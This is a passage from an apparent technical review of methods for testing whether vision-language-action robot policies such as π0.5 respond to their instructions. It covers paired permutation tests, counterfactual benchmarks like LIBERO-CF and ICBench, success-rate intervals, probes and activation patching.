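|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e under A, −e under B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.60 |
| +1 with probability 0.9 under A and 0.6 under B, otherwise −1 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| +1 or −1 equally often under A, always 0 under B | 0 | 1 | 0.35 | 1 | 1 |

The middle row could describe a robot that heads for a cup on the right (+1) or on the left (−1). Two independent actions, one from each instruction, differ with probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42. Differing actions are 2 apart, so 2·E‖X − Y‖ = 2 × 2 × 0.42 = 1.68. The expected distance between two independent actions from the same instruction is 0.36 for A and 0.96 for B. Subtracting both from 1.68 leaves 0.36.

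### A permutation test that keeps the pairs

When these distances are computed directly from a finite set of samples, they are almost always above zero, even if the two distributions are identical. The tester therefore needs to know what values to expect if the instruction has no effect.

The ordinary permutation test pools all 2N chunks, assigns the labels A and B at random, and recomputes the distance many times. It assumes the chunks are independent, but pairing the noise makes them dependent. In the example with e and −e, the difference between the two sample means has twice the variance that the test assumes. A test of the means at the 5% level would report an effect in about 17% of experiments, even though the distributions are identical. When the noise shifts the actions under both instructions the same way, which is more likely, the test misses real effects.

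The paired version keeps a_i and b_i together:

1. Compute the distance between the two sets of chunks.
2. For each noise array, toss a coin and, on heads, swap a_i and b_i as whole chunks.
3. Recompute the distance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times and count how often the new distance is at least as large as the original. The p-value is this count plus 1, divided by 10,001.

The test is exact if, when the instruction has no effect, swapping the labels within a pair leaves the pair's joint distribution unchanged. The two action distributions can be identical without meeting this condition, so as a test of whether they are equal, the p-value is an approximation that improves with N. Drawing separate noise for each instruction and using the ordinary version of the test makes it exact, but this loses the cancellation that shared noise provides.

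### How many samples the two-cup case needs

With only two possible actions, +1 and −1, the energy distance is four times the squared difference between the proportions of +1, so testing whether the distance is zero is the same as testing whether the proportions differ. Such a test is usually designed to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level.

With separate noise for each instruction, the standard formula for comparing proportions of 0.9 and 0.6 gives 32 samples per instruction. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed when samples are this small, and correcting for this raises it to about 38.

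With shared noise, the paired test depends only on pairs in which the two actions disagree. In the best case, every draw that leads to the right cup under B also leads there under A. Then 30% of pairs disagree, all in the same direction. Six such pairs give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.031, while five give 0.063. The tester needs 25 noise arrays for an 80% chance of at least six disagreeing pairs. In the worst case, the noise has opposite effects under the two instructions. Then half the pairs disagree, one in five of those in the wrong direction, and the tester needs about 42 arrays.

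Fifty arrays would therefore be enough for this effect. For proportions of 0.9 and 0.8, the number of samples needed per instruction with separate noise rises to 199, which still takes only about 11 seconds to compute on π0. These numbers apply to one quantity that the tester picked in advance, such as whether the hand moves left or right. Adding hundreds of dimensions that the instruction barely affects to the test makes the same effect harder to find.

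### Why averages mislead when there are several modes

A distribution has several modes when its actions cluster around separate options, such as two cups. The last row of the table shows a difference that doesn't appear in the means. A difference in means can also be misleading. In the two-cup case, the means differ by 0.6, but no action shifts by a small amount. If the actions are paired so that as many as possible stay the same, 70% of the pairs don't change and 30% jump by 2.

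Those 30% are easy to miss. If the flow preserves the order of the noise values, as an exact one-dimensional flow does, the policy goes to the right-hand cup under A when the noise is above −1.28 and under B when it is above −0.25. Only draws between these thresholds lead to different cups under the two instructions. A tester who makes the policy deterministic by using a single array of zeros as the noise would see the right-hand cup both times and conclude that the instruction has no effect. This shortcut is tempting because π0.5 works well with zero noise. Lee and colleagues measured 95.7% success on LIBERO with it, compared with 93.8% with ordinary noise.

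Trained policies can produce action distributions with several modes. In *RoboPrompt*, Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 and two other policies on demonstrations that led to three different goals. Without intervention, the policies favoured some goals over others. The Gaussian formula for a = μ + Σ^½ ε does not apply to such distributions, and pairing no longer cancels the noise cleanly near a boundary between modes. A histogram of the paired differences shows the problem as one peak at zero and another far away. The tester can then assign each chunk to a mode and compare the proportions between instructions.

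### Chunk positions and the gripper

An average over the whole chunk can hide when the instruction starts to affect the actions. The commands may at first continue the current movement under both instructions and diverge only later. If they diverge late in the chunk, the robot may never execute the commands that differ. For example, on LIBERO, *ScaleVLA* predicts 16 steps but executes only eight before it predicts again. The tester should therefore compute the distance at each position and mark where execution stops. Testing each position separately would raise the chance of a false positive, so the permutation test can use the largest distance over all executed positions as its single statistic.

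If the commands are relative movements, their sum over the executed steps is the planned displacement of the hand. This is often the easiest quantity to interpret for instructions such as "left" and "right", since its sign can be predicted from the instruction.

The gripper needs to be measured separately from the hand's position and rotation because its command is usually close to either open or closed. On a scale from −1 to 1, changing from open to closed adds a difference of 2, whereas a meaningful change in the hand's direction may add only 0.1 per step. A combined distance would mostly measure when the gripper closes. It is clearer to report the share of chunks in which the gripper closes and the step at which it does so.

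### Repeating the measurement in other states

More noise samples make the estimate of the instruction's effect more precise for one observation, but they don't measure its effect for others. The tester has to repeat the procedure in several states, which should come from different rollouts (complete runs of the robot from different starting arrangements). Two images taken a fiftieth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so the instruction will probably have a similar effect in both.

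Suppose a tester takes 20 states from each of 10 rollouts, and the effects within a rollout have a correlation of 0.8. The variance of the average is then 1 + 19 × 0.8 = 16.2 times as large as it would be with 200 independent states, so the 200 states provide about as much information as 12 independent ones. The tester can account for this simply by averaging the effect within each rollout and calculating the uncertainty from the 10 rollout averages.

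It also helps to analyze states from different stages of the task separately. The instruction could have a large effect in one stage and none in another, such as before and after the grasp, and an average over both would not describe either stage.

### When is an effect large?

The baseline paraphrases also provide a unit for measuring the effect. The tester runs the same noise arrays under several paraphrases of A, then divides the distance between the actions for A and B by the typical distance between the actions for A and those for its paraphrases.

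In the two-cup case, suppose a paraphrase of A lowers the probability of the right cup from 0.9 to 0.8. The energy distance between the paraphrase and A is 0.04, and the distance for the task change is nine times as large. The W₁ distance is 0.6 for the task change and 0.2 for the paraphrase, so the ratio is three. Both ratios are correct. They differ because the energy distance here depends on the square of the difference in proportions, while W₁ depends on the difference itself. Either ratio becomes unstable when the paraphrase effect is close to zero, so the tester should report the two distances and their ratio.

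Dividing the change by the spread due to noise shows whether the words affect the action more than the random draw does. In the two-cup case, the standard deviation of the action is 0.6 under A and 0.98 under B, and the root mean square of the two is 0.81. The difference in means, 0.6, is about three quarters of that. For whole chunks, Lee and colleagues define the spread M as the average squared distance between a chunk and the mean chunk for the same input.

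This scaling can make one model look more responsive to language than another just because the first responds less to noise. Their corrections lowered M for GR00T N1.7 from 5.59 to 1.53 on data from Google's robot. The same shift between two instructions, divided by √M, would therefore look 1.9 times as large after the corrections. Dividing by the paraphrase effect avoids this particular problem.

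No published study appears to report any of the three distances between a flow-matching VLA's action distributions under different instructions. *LA4VLA* compares endpoints, and Wulff and Cangelosi score actions against the original demonstration. *STAGE* (2026) uses a procedure similar to the single-state one, but with OpenVLA, which predicts discrete action tokens instead of denoising. When *STAGE* swapped the target object in the instruction in 100 examples, the predicted action changed by 1.29 on average. That number is hard to interpret without a paraphrase baseline.

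## Running changed instructions through whole tasks

An instruction can change a sampled chunk without changing which task the robot completes. Suppose the hand's planned paths under two instructions are five millimetres apart. If the gripper opens several centimetres wider than a cup, it will close on the same cup either way. But a shift too small to notice in one chunk can also grow over later chunks until the robot completes a different task. To find out whether the instruction affects which task the robot completes, the tester has to run the policy until the task ends, with each new chunk based on the results of the robot's earlier actions.

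### How a small shift fades or grows

Let x_k be the hand's distance, after k chunks, from where it would have been under instruction A. Instruction B pushes the hand sideways by b in every chunk, and the policy's reaction to the new images multiplies the existing offset by λ:

x_(k+1) = λ·x_k + b

Suppose each chunk pushes the hand 1 mm off its old path. If λ is 0.5, the policy corrects half of any offset in each cycle, and the hand stays within 2 mm of that path. If λ is 1, the policy corrects none of the offset, and the pushes add up to 10 mm after ten chunks. If λ is 1.3, the existing offset grows by 30% in each cycle, and the hand is 43 mm away after ten chunks.

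In a real scene, λ changes during the task. Close to a familiar object, the demonstrations converge on it, so the policy tends to correct small offsets. Midway between two objects, the demonstrations separate, so a small offset towards one of them tends to grow. Whether a given push changes the outcome can therefore depend on where on the table it occurs. A measurement at one saved state gives b but not λ, which depends on how the policy responds to later images.

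Noise pairing also helps less over a whole task. During the first chunk, two runs with the same start state and noise differ only in their instructions. After that, their images differ too, so the shared noise no longer isolates the effect of the words at each step. Starting both runs identically is still worthwhile because it removes differences in the initial layout, but the tester needs many runs to average over the other differences.

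### Scoring a trial

A single success rate mixes several outcomes. Fang and colleagues use three scores, which separate most of them:

- contact with the instructed object, which they call the grounding rate;
- completion of the instructed task;
- completion of the old training task, the one that the demonstrations showed in that layout.

A robot that touches the instructed object but fails to finish went to the right place but may lack the skill for the rest of the task. One that completes the training task instead has taken a vision shortcut. If the robot does neither, the new words may have disrupted its movements, or it may have hesitated between two objects until time ran out. Watching video of the trial is the easiest way to tell these cases apart.

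The scores need a comparison with the original instruction, from the same start states. Let A be the training task and B the new one. The instruction's effect on each is

redirection = P(B completed | told B) − P(B completed | told A)

disruption = P(A completed | told A) − P(A completed | told B)

A policy that fails whenever the instruction is unfamiliar scores high on disruption and zero on redirection. Only redirection shows that the new instruction made the policy do the new task. The same subtraction is useful when measuring contact, because a hand can brush against one object on its way to another.

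The hand's final position is a poor substitute for these scores. Grant and colleagues changed the object name in π0.5's instructions and compared where the hand finished. The name explained 5.7% of the variance in final position on LIBERO-Object (220 trials), which was not significant (p = 0.25), and 1.6% on LIBERO-Goal (180 trials). They conclude that π0.5 needs an object name to engage with the task but does not use the name to determine where to go. But every LIBERO-Object task ends at the same basket, so a robot that always picked up the named object would also finish in about the same place. Recording which object the gripper touched first would avoid this problem.

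### LIBERO-CF

LIBERO-CF, the benchmark that Fang and colleagues built, assigns new but feasible tasks to LIBERO's existing layouts. It has 50 tasks in four suites:

- CF-Spatial (15 tasks) asks for objects that were only background during training.
- CF-Object (10 tasks) names a different object from the one in the demonstrations.
- CF-Long (10 tasks) has several stages and involves new targets.
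- CF-OOD (15 tasks) asks for objects that the policy never saw during fine-tuning.

Fang and colleagues ran the officially released LIBERO checkpoints of π0.5 and π0, which generate actions by denoising, and of OpenVLA-OFT, which doesn't. Each policy got 50 trials per task, 2,500 in all. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of trials with the instructed object or task, and the second is the percentage with the training object or task. The averages weight the four suites equally.

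| Suite | π0.5, contact | π0.5, completion | π0, contact | π0, completion | OpenVLA-OFT (no denoising), contact | OpenVLA-OFT (no denoising), completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF-Spatial | 39.3 / 61.3 | 24.4 / 56.9 | 70.9 / 37.1 | 34.4 / 19.1 | 6.8 / 84.7 | 1.1 / 80.7 |
| CF-Object | 11.4 / 68.8 | 5.8 / 66.8 | 6.0 / 59.4 | 0.0 / 45.0 | 2.0 / 99.6 | 0.0 / 97.6 |
| CF-Long | 51.6 / 58.4 | 15.8 / 50.4 | 20.4 / 83.1 | 1.1 / 63.1 | 4.0 / 62.9 | 0.2 / 54.4 |
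| CF-OOD | 20.7 / 74.0 | 6.9 / 69.6 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 2.7 / 52.9 | 6.0 / 87.3 | 0.1 / 81.7 |
| Average | 30.8 / 65.6 | 13.2 / 60.9 | 28.8 / 63.0 | 9.6 / 45.0 | 4.7 / 83.6 | 0.4 / 78.6 |

On average, π0.5 touched the instructed object in 30.8% of trials and completed the new task in 13.2%, but it completed the training task in 60.9%. If no trial completed both tasks, about 26% completed neither. For π0 on CF-Spatial, the contact rates for the instructed object and the training task's object add up to 108%, so the robot touched both in at least 8% of those trials.

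These results show a strong vision shortcut, but they don't show that the words had no effect. With its normal instructions, π0.5 completes 96.9% of LIBERO trials on average, so changing the instruction lowered completion of the training task by about 36 percentage points. Completion fell by about 49 points for π0, from 94.2% to 45.0%, and by about 19 points for OpenVLA-OFT. The comparison is rough, because LIBERO-CF does not use every layout equally often and CF-OOD adds unfamiliar objects. Still, changing the instruction lowered completion of the training task much more than it raised completion of the new one. For π0.5, the rise was at most 13.2 points, and that assumes it never did the new tasks by accident.

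Grasp positions from 50 trials on CF-Spatial show this partial effect. Under the training instruction, π0.5's grasps clustered tightly around the training object. Under the new instruction, they spread over both the training object and the new one. With no instruction, most were at the training object.

The averages hide large differences between suites. On CF-Spatial, π0 completed 34.4% of the new tasks, which was higher than its success rate on the training tasks there and higher than π0.5's rate. On CF-Object it completed none. X-VLA, a flow-matching policy with 0.9 billion parameters that Fang and colleagues tested separately, averaged 13.8% on the instructed tasks and 39.3% on the training tasks. Nearly all of its success on the instructed tasks came from CF-Long, where it completed 47.6% of them and only 9.1% of the training tasks. In the other three suites it completed between 0% and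 4.4% of the instructed tasks. Which policy appears to follow language better may therefore depend on the suite the tester picks.

Some of the failures occur because π0.5 lacks the skill to do the instructed task. After touching the training object, it completed the task about 93% of the time (60.9 completions per 65.6 contacts), compared with about 43% for instructed objects (13.2 per 30.8). The earlier check without the training object also showed that π0.5 can do many but not all of the CF-Spatial tasks. Missing skill is a weaker explanation for π0.5 completing the training task instead, because being unable to do the new task would not by itself make a robot carry out the old one.

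### What happens when the instruction is removed

The table lists published success rates on each scene's own task when the policy gets a null instruction or no instruction. The rate with the true instruction is in brackets.

| Policy | Tested by | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Fang and colleagues | 68.2 (98.8) | 56.6 (98.2) | 10.2 (98.0) | 71.6 (92.4) |
| π0.5 | Grant and colleagues | 55.0 (91.0) | 31.6 (91.0) | 5.8 (92.6) | 56.6 (86.4) |
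| π0 | Fang and colleagues | 28.0 (96.8) | 26.8 (98.8) | 3.4 (95.8) | 15.6 (85.2) |
| X-VLA | Grant and colleagues | 48.0 (98.0) | 60.0 (100.0) | 10.0 (94.0) | 28.0 (87.6) |
| GR00T N1.5 | Grant and colleagues | – | 70.0 (93.0) | 0.0 (97.0) | 67.0 (83.0) |
| SmolVLA | Grant and colleagues | – | 0.0 (89.2) | – | – |
| OpenVLA-OFT (no denoising) | Fang and colleagues | 83.2 (97.6) | 98.2 (98.4) | 10.0 (97.9) | 85.0 (94.5) |
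| OpenVLA-OFT (no denoising) | Grant and colleagues | 58.0 (92.0) | 96.0 (100.0) | 12.0 (98.0) | – |

Every policy tested on LIBERO-Goal falls to a success rate of 12% or less when the instruction is changed. The few successes are probably coincidental. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* examined them for OpenVLA-OFT and found that the policy carries out one default task, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it, and succeeds only when the instruction happens to ask for that task. In LIBERO-Object, by contrast, each target comes with its own arrangement of distractors, so a policy can recognise the task from the layout.

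The two sets of results for π0.5 put the suites in the same order, but the numbers differ. On LIBERO-Object, Fang and colleagues measured 56.6% and Grant and colleagues measured 31.6%. At least three differences between the experiments could explain the gap.

The first difference is the policy itself. Fang and colleagues used the official π0.5 checkpoint, while Grant and colleagues ran π0.5 with LeRobot, an open-source robotics library. Even with the true instruction, the LeRobot version completed 91.0% of LIBERO-Object trials, compared with 98.2% for the official checkpoint, so the checkpoint or the software around it affected the results. This explains only part of the gap, since without the instruction π0.5 kept 58% of its normal success in one experiment and 35% in the other. Grant and colleagues also stopped every episode after 300 steps, which could lower the success rate of a policy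 that hesitates.

The second is the start states. The version of LeRobot that Grant and colleagues used fixes one start state per task, so their 500 trials cover only ten layouts, each repeated 50 times with different noise. If π0.5 without an instruction always succeeds in some layouts and always fails in others, those trials provide little more information than ten would. The 95% interval around 31.6% would then run from about 12% to 62%, which includes the other team's result. OpenVLA-OFT shows some evidence of such a pattern. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports that it succeeds 61% to 64% of the time on LIBERO-Spatial with unreadable instructions, with an all-or-nothing split between tasks. Grant and colleagues also measured 22.0% for π0.5 on LIBERO-Object in a smaller batch of 50 trials, so the low figure is at least repeatable in their set-up.

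The third is how they removed the language. Grant and colleagues passed in an empty string. Fang and colleagues describe dropping the language input, and they dropped the language tokens when they trained vision-only versions of π0 and π0.5. An empty string can leave any fixed text that the software adds around the instruction, so the backbone may receive different input in the two cases. Running both kinds of removal on one checkpoint, from the same start states, would show how much this matters.

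On LIBERO-Goal the corresponding figures are 10.2% and 5.8%. A policy that attempted one default task whatever the instruction could produce the first figure by always completing that task, and the second by completing it a little more than half the time. The difference is therefore weak evidence of whether π0.5 uses its instructions.

SmolVLA is the clearest counterexample to the general claim that these policies ignore language. Grant and colleagues conclude that language becomes necessary only when the scene is ambiguous. But LIBERO-Object scenes are enough to identify the task, and SmolVLA's success rate there still fell from 89.2% to zero in 500 trials with an empty instruction. The empty string may simply have broken its movements, but that would still mean that removing the instruction changed its actions. The drop was much smaller for a SmolVLA checkpoint that Grant and colleagues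 tested on MetaWorld, the benchmark of 50 simulated tabletop tasks it was trained on. Without an instruction, its success rate fell from 85.0% to 82.0% on the easy tasks and from 62.0% to 41.0% on the hard ones. Sensitivity to the instruction therefore depends on the fine-tuning data as well as the architecture.

π0 shows why a low score without an instruction does not imply good instruction following. It averaged 18.5% across the four suites with the language removed. On LIBERO-CF, where the instruction asked for something else, it completed the training task in 45.0% of trials. On the long tasks the contrast is larger still, 15.6% against 63.1%. The likely reason is that a normal sentence, even the wrong one, keeps π0 working well enough to carry out the task that the scene suggests, whereas missing text disrupts it. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* points the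 same way. With "do something" as the instruction and that paper's steering method added, π0 completed 79.0% of LIBERO-Spatial trials and 69.4% on LIBERO-Long. The steering may have contributed, so this is only weak support. A tester who wants to know how strong the vision shortcut is should use a counterfactual instruction as well as a null one.

### Negated and swapped instructions

In Grant and colleagues' negation test, π0.5 did the forbidden task in 29 of 30 trials (96.7%, 95% interval 83% to 99%). Under the normal instruction, it did the task in 26 of 30 (86.7%, 95% interval 70% to 95%). A difference at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.35), so there is no clear evidence that negation made π0.5 more likely to do the task.

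The effect of replacing the whole instruction with another task's varies widely between suites. In trials that Grant and colleagues ran as controls for another experiment, π0.5's success on the original LIBERO-Goal task fell from 91.5% to 0.0% (236 trials per condition). On LIBERO-Spatial it fell from 100% to 64.7%, though in only 34 trials. The new instruction stops the policy from completing the original task when ten tasks share one scene, but often doesn't when the layout identifies a single task.

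These rates do not include how often the robot completed the new task. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports both measures for π0.5. One part of its 5,400-episode experiment kept the initial state fixed and changed the instruction to another task in the same scene. The policy completed the instructed task in 28% of these episodes, the scene's original task in 30% and neither in 42%. A test that scored only the instructed task would not have separated the episodes where the policy completed neither task from the vision shortcuts, where it completed the original one.

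Changing one object name in an instruction can lower success more than removing the instruction. GR00T N1.5 completed 70.0% of LIBERO-Object tasks and 67.0% of LIBERO-Long tasks without an instruction, but 50.0% and 47.0% with the wrong object name. The wrong name evidently made the policy less likely to carry out the task that the scene suggested, though it still did so about half the time. X-VLA showed no such consistent drop. Its success on LIBERO-Object was 60% to 90% with wrong object names, compared with 60.0% without an instruction.

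### ICBench and contradictory instructions

The white-bowl and wine-bottle examples from Zhang and colleagues come from ICBench, a benchmark that covers 30 tasks from LIBERO-Spatial, LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Goal. ICBench keeps the scene the same and changes the instruction so that it falsely describes the object to pick up, the destination, or both, or includes an impossible spatial relation. Each version of each task has 50 trials. The table shows how often the two denoising policies still completed the original task.

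| Policy and suite | Normal | False object | False destination | Both false | Impossible relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, Spatial | 97.4 | 96.2 | 97.8 | 96.4 | 97.6 |
| π0.5, Object | 98.4 | 96.2 | 90.4 | 96.4 | 88.2 |
| π0.5, Goal | 97.6 | 93.8 | 90.4 | 94.2 | 93.6 |
| π0, Spatial | 96.8 | 90.4 | 96.2 | 89.8 | 92.4 |
| π0, Object | 98.8 | 93.8 | 90.2 | 98.2 | 91.6 |
| π0, Goal | 95.8 | 90.2 | 84.4 | 88.2 | 76.4 |

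OpenVLA-OFT, without denoising, completed the original task in 90.2% to 99.8% of trials with a contradictory instruction.

Zhang and colleagues subtract the success rate under the contradictory instruction from the rate under the normal one and call the difference the linguistic grounding score. π0 has the highest score, 19.4 points, with impossible relations on LIBERO-Goal, while the highest for π0.5 is 10.2. The researchers take this as a sign that π0 grounds language slightly better than π0.5.

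The score measures disruption, though, and a policy can lose success because the wording is odd, without responding to any contradiction. A policy that responded to contradictions should do at least as badly when both descriptions are false as when only one is. But in four of the table's six rows, the policy completed the task more often when both were false than when only the destination was. On LIBERO-Object, π0 succeeded 98.2% of the time with both false and 90.2% with only the destination false, a difference far too large to be chance with about 500 trials in each cell. Individual words seem to reduce the policy's success for reasons unrelated to whether they describe the scene correctly. π0's supposed advantage also doesn't carry over to LIBERO-CF, where it completed fewer of the instructed tasks on average than π0.5.

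### LIBERO-PRO, LIBERO-Plus and LangGap

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) attributes LIBERO scores above 90% largely to rote memorisation of the training set. Its test changes the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction or the task itself. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) follows the official protocol and runs 20 trials for each of the ten tasks in a suite, or 200 for every combination of suite and change. The *LIBERO PRO Webpage* gives the main result as a drop from over 90% to 0.0%.

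That headline combines failures with different causes. According to the summary by Grant and colleagues, an instruction for an untrained task reduced success to about 0% in every suite. Moving the objects slightly while keeping the instruction the same had almost as large an effect. Success fell to 0% on all LIBERO tasks for π0 and for the original OpenVLA, which doesn't denoise, and from 92–98% to 8–38% for π0.5. The position results help explain how these policies find objects, but they don't show whether the policies use the words, since a policy that understood every word would fail in the same way if it reached for the object's old location.

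The result for new tasks is relevant to language, but it again measures only success on the new task. A robot could score zero by carrying on with the old task, by going to the right object and dropping it, or by stopping. LIBERO-CF's separate rates show that when π0.5 fails, it most often carries on with the old task, at least in that benchmark.

*LIBERO-Plus* changes seven features of the test, including the camera viewpoint, the lighting and the robot's starting pose. Only one of the seven is language, and a language model changes it by paraphrasing the instruction, so the scores have the same weakness as any paraphrase test. LIBERO-Gen, another benchmark based on LIBERO, also changes the instruction's meaning. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts*, which introduces LIBERO-Gen, reports that high-scoring models barely reacted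 to changes in meaning but failed after trivial changes to the surroundings.

Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, take the same approach as LIBERO-CF. They keep the tabletop layout fixed, vary the meaning of the instruction along four dimensions, and use many more of the possible pick-and-place tasks in each layout. They test π0.5 and check whether extra training data helps. Training on one added task raised success from 0% to 90%, and training on many raised it from 0% to 28%.

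The 90% result shows that π0.5 can learn such a task, but not that it has learned to use the instruction to choose it. If the new demonstrations made the new task the default for that layout, the policy could reach 90% by replacing one vision shortcut with another. Giving the retrained policy the old instruction in the same layout would test for this. The 28% result is more informative about language, because a policy cannot satisfy several instructions in one layout with a single default.

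### How precise the success rates are

The table gives 95% intervals for typical trial counts, using Wilson's method, which stays accurate near 0% and 100%. The limits for an observed rate of 90% are 100% minus the limits for 10%.

| Trials | Observed 0% | Observed 10% | Observed 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0–28% | 2–40% | 24–76% |
| 30 | 0–11% | 3–26% | 33–67% |
| 50 | 0–7% | 4–21% | 37–63% |
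| 200 | 0–2% | 7–15% | 43–57% |
| 500 | 0–0.8% | 8–13% | 46–54% |

Ten trials, a common number on real robots, can distinguish a policy that nearly always follows instructions from one that almost never does, but they reveal little about smaller differences. Two hundred trials without a success are enough to show that the true success rate is close to zero.

The intervals assume independent trials, and trials of the same task usually aren't. π0.5 completed 24.4% of the 750 trials on CF-Spatial. Treating them all as independent gives an interval of 21.5% to 27.6%. If each of the 15 tasks either always succeeded or always failed, the effective sample size would be 15 and the interval would be roughly 10% to 50%. The correct width is probably somewhere between the two. The narrow interval describes π0.5's performance on these 15 tasks, but generalizing to new instructions also requires accounting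 for the choice of tasks.

The completion rate also depends on how results are averaged. LIBERO-CF gives each suite equal weight, although two suites have 15 tasks and two have ten. Weighting every task equally would raise π0's completion rate for instructed tasks from 9.6% to about 11%, because π0 does best on one of the 15-task suites. Readers can choose the average and interval that fit their question if a paper publishes the success rate for every task, with the number of distinct start states.

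## Testing whether the backbone encodes the instruction and can pass on a goal

Whole-task trials can show that an instruction did not change a policy's actions, but not where the failure occurred. The backbone may not have encoded the new goal, or it may have encoded the goal without this affecting the action expert. To distinguish these cases, a tester has to examine the backbone's internal states and then change them.

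### What a probe can read

A probe is usually linear, and training it leaves the network unchanged. For a recorded state h, a linear probe computes a score w_c·h + b_c for each class c and picks the class with the highest score. High accuracy on new states means a weighted sum of the state's numbers is enough to tell the classes apart.

Grant and colleagues claim over 99% accuracy at recognising the type of prompt for every language-conditioned model, but their detailed results give a figure only for π0.5's backbone, 99.3%. The robot's goal was harder to recover. A probe on the same backbone identified it with 56.4% accuracy at layer 0, 76.4% at layer 13 and 68.9% at the final layer, 17.

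Even a perfect probe would not show that the policy uses the information the probe recovers. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, s for the scene and g for the instruction, and the next layer multiplies g by zero. A probe can recover g without error, but changing g cannot affect the action. This is possible because the probe has its own trained weights, which need not resemble the weights the rest of the policy applies to the same state.

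A probe placed at the instruction's positions may only recognise words. In a backbone like π0's, the first layer's input at image positions contains nothing about the instruction, so a probe that succeeds at those positions in a later layer shows that information about the instruction has spread to them. Testing the probe on paraphrases left out of its training helps to tell whether it detects the goal or just the exact wording.

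### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a network into another and measures how the output changes. The tester runs the policy twice on the same images and noise, once with the true instruction and once with meaningless filler, and stores the states from both runs. The tester then repeats one run, overwrites chosen states with those from the other, and lets the remaining layers compute the output. The tester can also patch only the stored keys and values, or patch states inside the action expert.

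Copying can go in two directions. Restoring copies a state from the true-instruction run into the filler run. If the robot now does the task, the copied state is enough to supply the goal, given everything else in that run. Corrupting copies a state from the filler run into the true-instruction run. If the robot stops doing the task, the policy needed the state that was replaced.

Restoring and corrupting can give different results. Suppose the goal reaches the action expert through both the instruction tokens and the image tokens. If either route is enough, restoring only one recovers the task, and corrupting only one doesn't affect it. If the expert needs both routes, restoring only one doesn't recover the task, and corrupting only one makes it fail.

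A failure after corruption is also ambiguous, because the new state may simply disrupt the policy. Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's backbone states on LIBERO-Spatial with those from another task but kept the correct instruction. Success fell from 100% to 20.6% in 34 trials. When they injected another task's backbone states into SmolVLA, the robot tended to stall until time ran out. Restoring success is less likely to happen by accident, since the robot has to complete a particular task.

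The usual score for restoring is the share of the lost success that the patch recovers:

recovered = (S_patched − S_filler) / (S_true − S_filler)

Here S is the success rate in each condition. In whole-task trials, the images soon differ between the two runs, so no stored state matches the current moment exactly. One workaround is to average the stored states over many moments.

### Supplying a goal without an instruction

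Grant and colleagues used averaged states to test whether an edit to the backbone could make a policy complete a chosen task with no instruction. To remove the instruction, they replaced it with their length-matched filler. They recorded the residual stream (each token's running vector, to which every layer adds its output) in three rollouts with the true instruction and three with the filler.

The edits apply only to the instruction positions. In causal backbones they also cover all later tokens, which can already contain information from the filler. Let m_p(true) and m_p(filler) be the average states at position p. The three kinds of edit are:

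- The patch replaces the current state with the true-instruction average: h_p ← m_p(true).
- The per-position gap keeps the current state and adds the average difference: h_p ← h_p + m_p(true) − m_p(filler).
- The single direction averages those differences over all positions, scales the result to a vector u of length 1, and adds it everywhere: h_p ← h_p + ρ‖h_p‖u. The number ρ sets the strength.

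The single direction is the most demanding test because it discards the differences between positions, so it can work only if the goal is represented in much the same way across the instruction.

Two controls test whether the content of an edit matters. One uses a random direction of the same size, to check whether any sufficiently large change would work. The other uses an edit computed from another task, to check whether any valid instruction state would get the policy working again. The table gives successes on the chosen task.

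| Model | True instruction | Filler, no edit | Patch | Per-position gap | Single direction | Random direction | Another task's edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 139/150 | 12/150 | 137/150 | – | 113/150 | 6/150 | 2/150 |
| SmolVLA | 46/50 | 0/50 | 44/50 | 26/50 | 0/150 | 0/150 | 1/150 |
| X-VLA | 86/90 | 2/90 | – | 50/90 | – | 3/90 | 0/90 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 91/100 | 3/100 | – | 93/100 | – | 10/100 | 0/100 |
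| OpenVLA-OFT (no denoising) | 30/30 | 6/30 | – | 8/30 | – | 6/30 | 0/30 |

SmolVLA ran five LIBERO-Object tasks, and the other models ran nine or ten LIBERO-Goal tasks. SmolVLA's counts for the single direction and the controls combine results from several strengths.

On π0.5, the patch recovered 98% of the success lost with the filler. Adding a single direction at layer 2 of the backbone recovered 80% and worked on nine of the ten tasks. With the single direction added at layer 5, the policy completed 74 of 150 episodes.

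The wrong-task control is the strongest evidence that these edits specify a goal. The edit from the chosen task succeeded in most episodes, while an edit from another task almost never did. All the LIBERO-Goal tasks share one scene, so an edit that only restored normal movement should have worked about equally well whichever task it came from. The control also helps explain why SmolVLA fails without an instruction on LIBERO-Object. Another task's edit rescued only 1 episode in 150, and it should have rescued more if SmolVLA needed only familiar-looking text states to move properly.

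The form of the signal differs between architectures. SmolVLA responded to differences added position by position, but not to the single direction at any strength tested. Averaging the differences over positions lowered GR00T N1.5's successes from 93 to 24 out of 100, and X-VLA's from 50 to 14 out of 90. X-VLA's language encoder spreads the instruction into the image tokens, so the edit had to cover that whole block of tokens.

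OpenVLA-OFT is the exception among the five. On the eight tasks that it never completed with the filler, it succeeded in 2 of 24 episodes with the per-position gap, compared with 24 of 24 with the true instruction. Each task had only three episodes, and the results include no patch for this model, so the failure of this one kind of edit doesn't show that the model's states contain no usable goal.

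The difference between the averages, and so the edit, may include information about the arm's movement as well as the words, because the arm moves differently in the true-instruction and filler rollouts and the instruction positions in π0.5 can attend to the images. Recording both instructions on identical images would remove this doubt. Grant and colleagues also point out that the edit restores a task the policy could already do, and that they did not test it against a competing instruction.

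### Blocking the instruction's routes to the action

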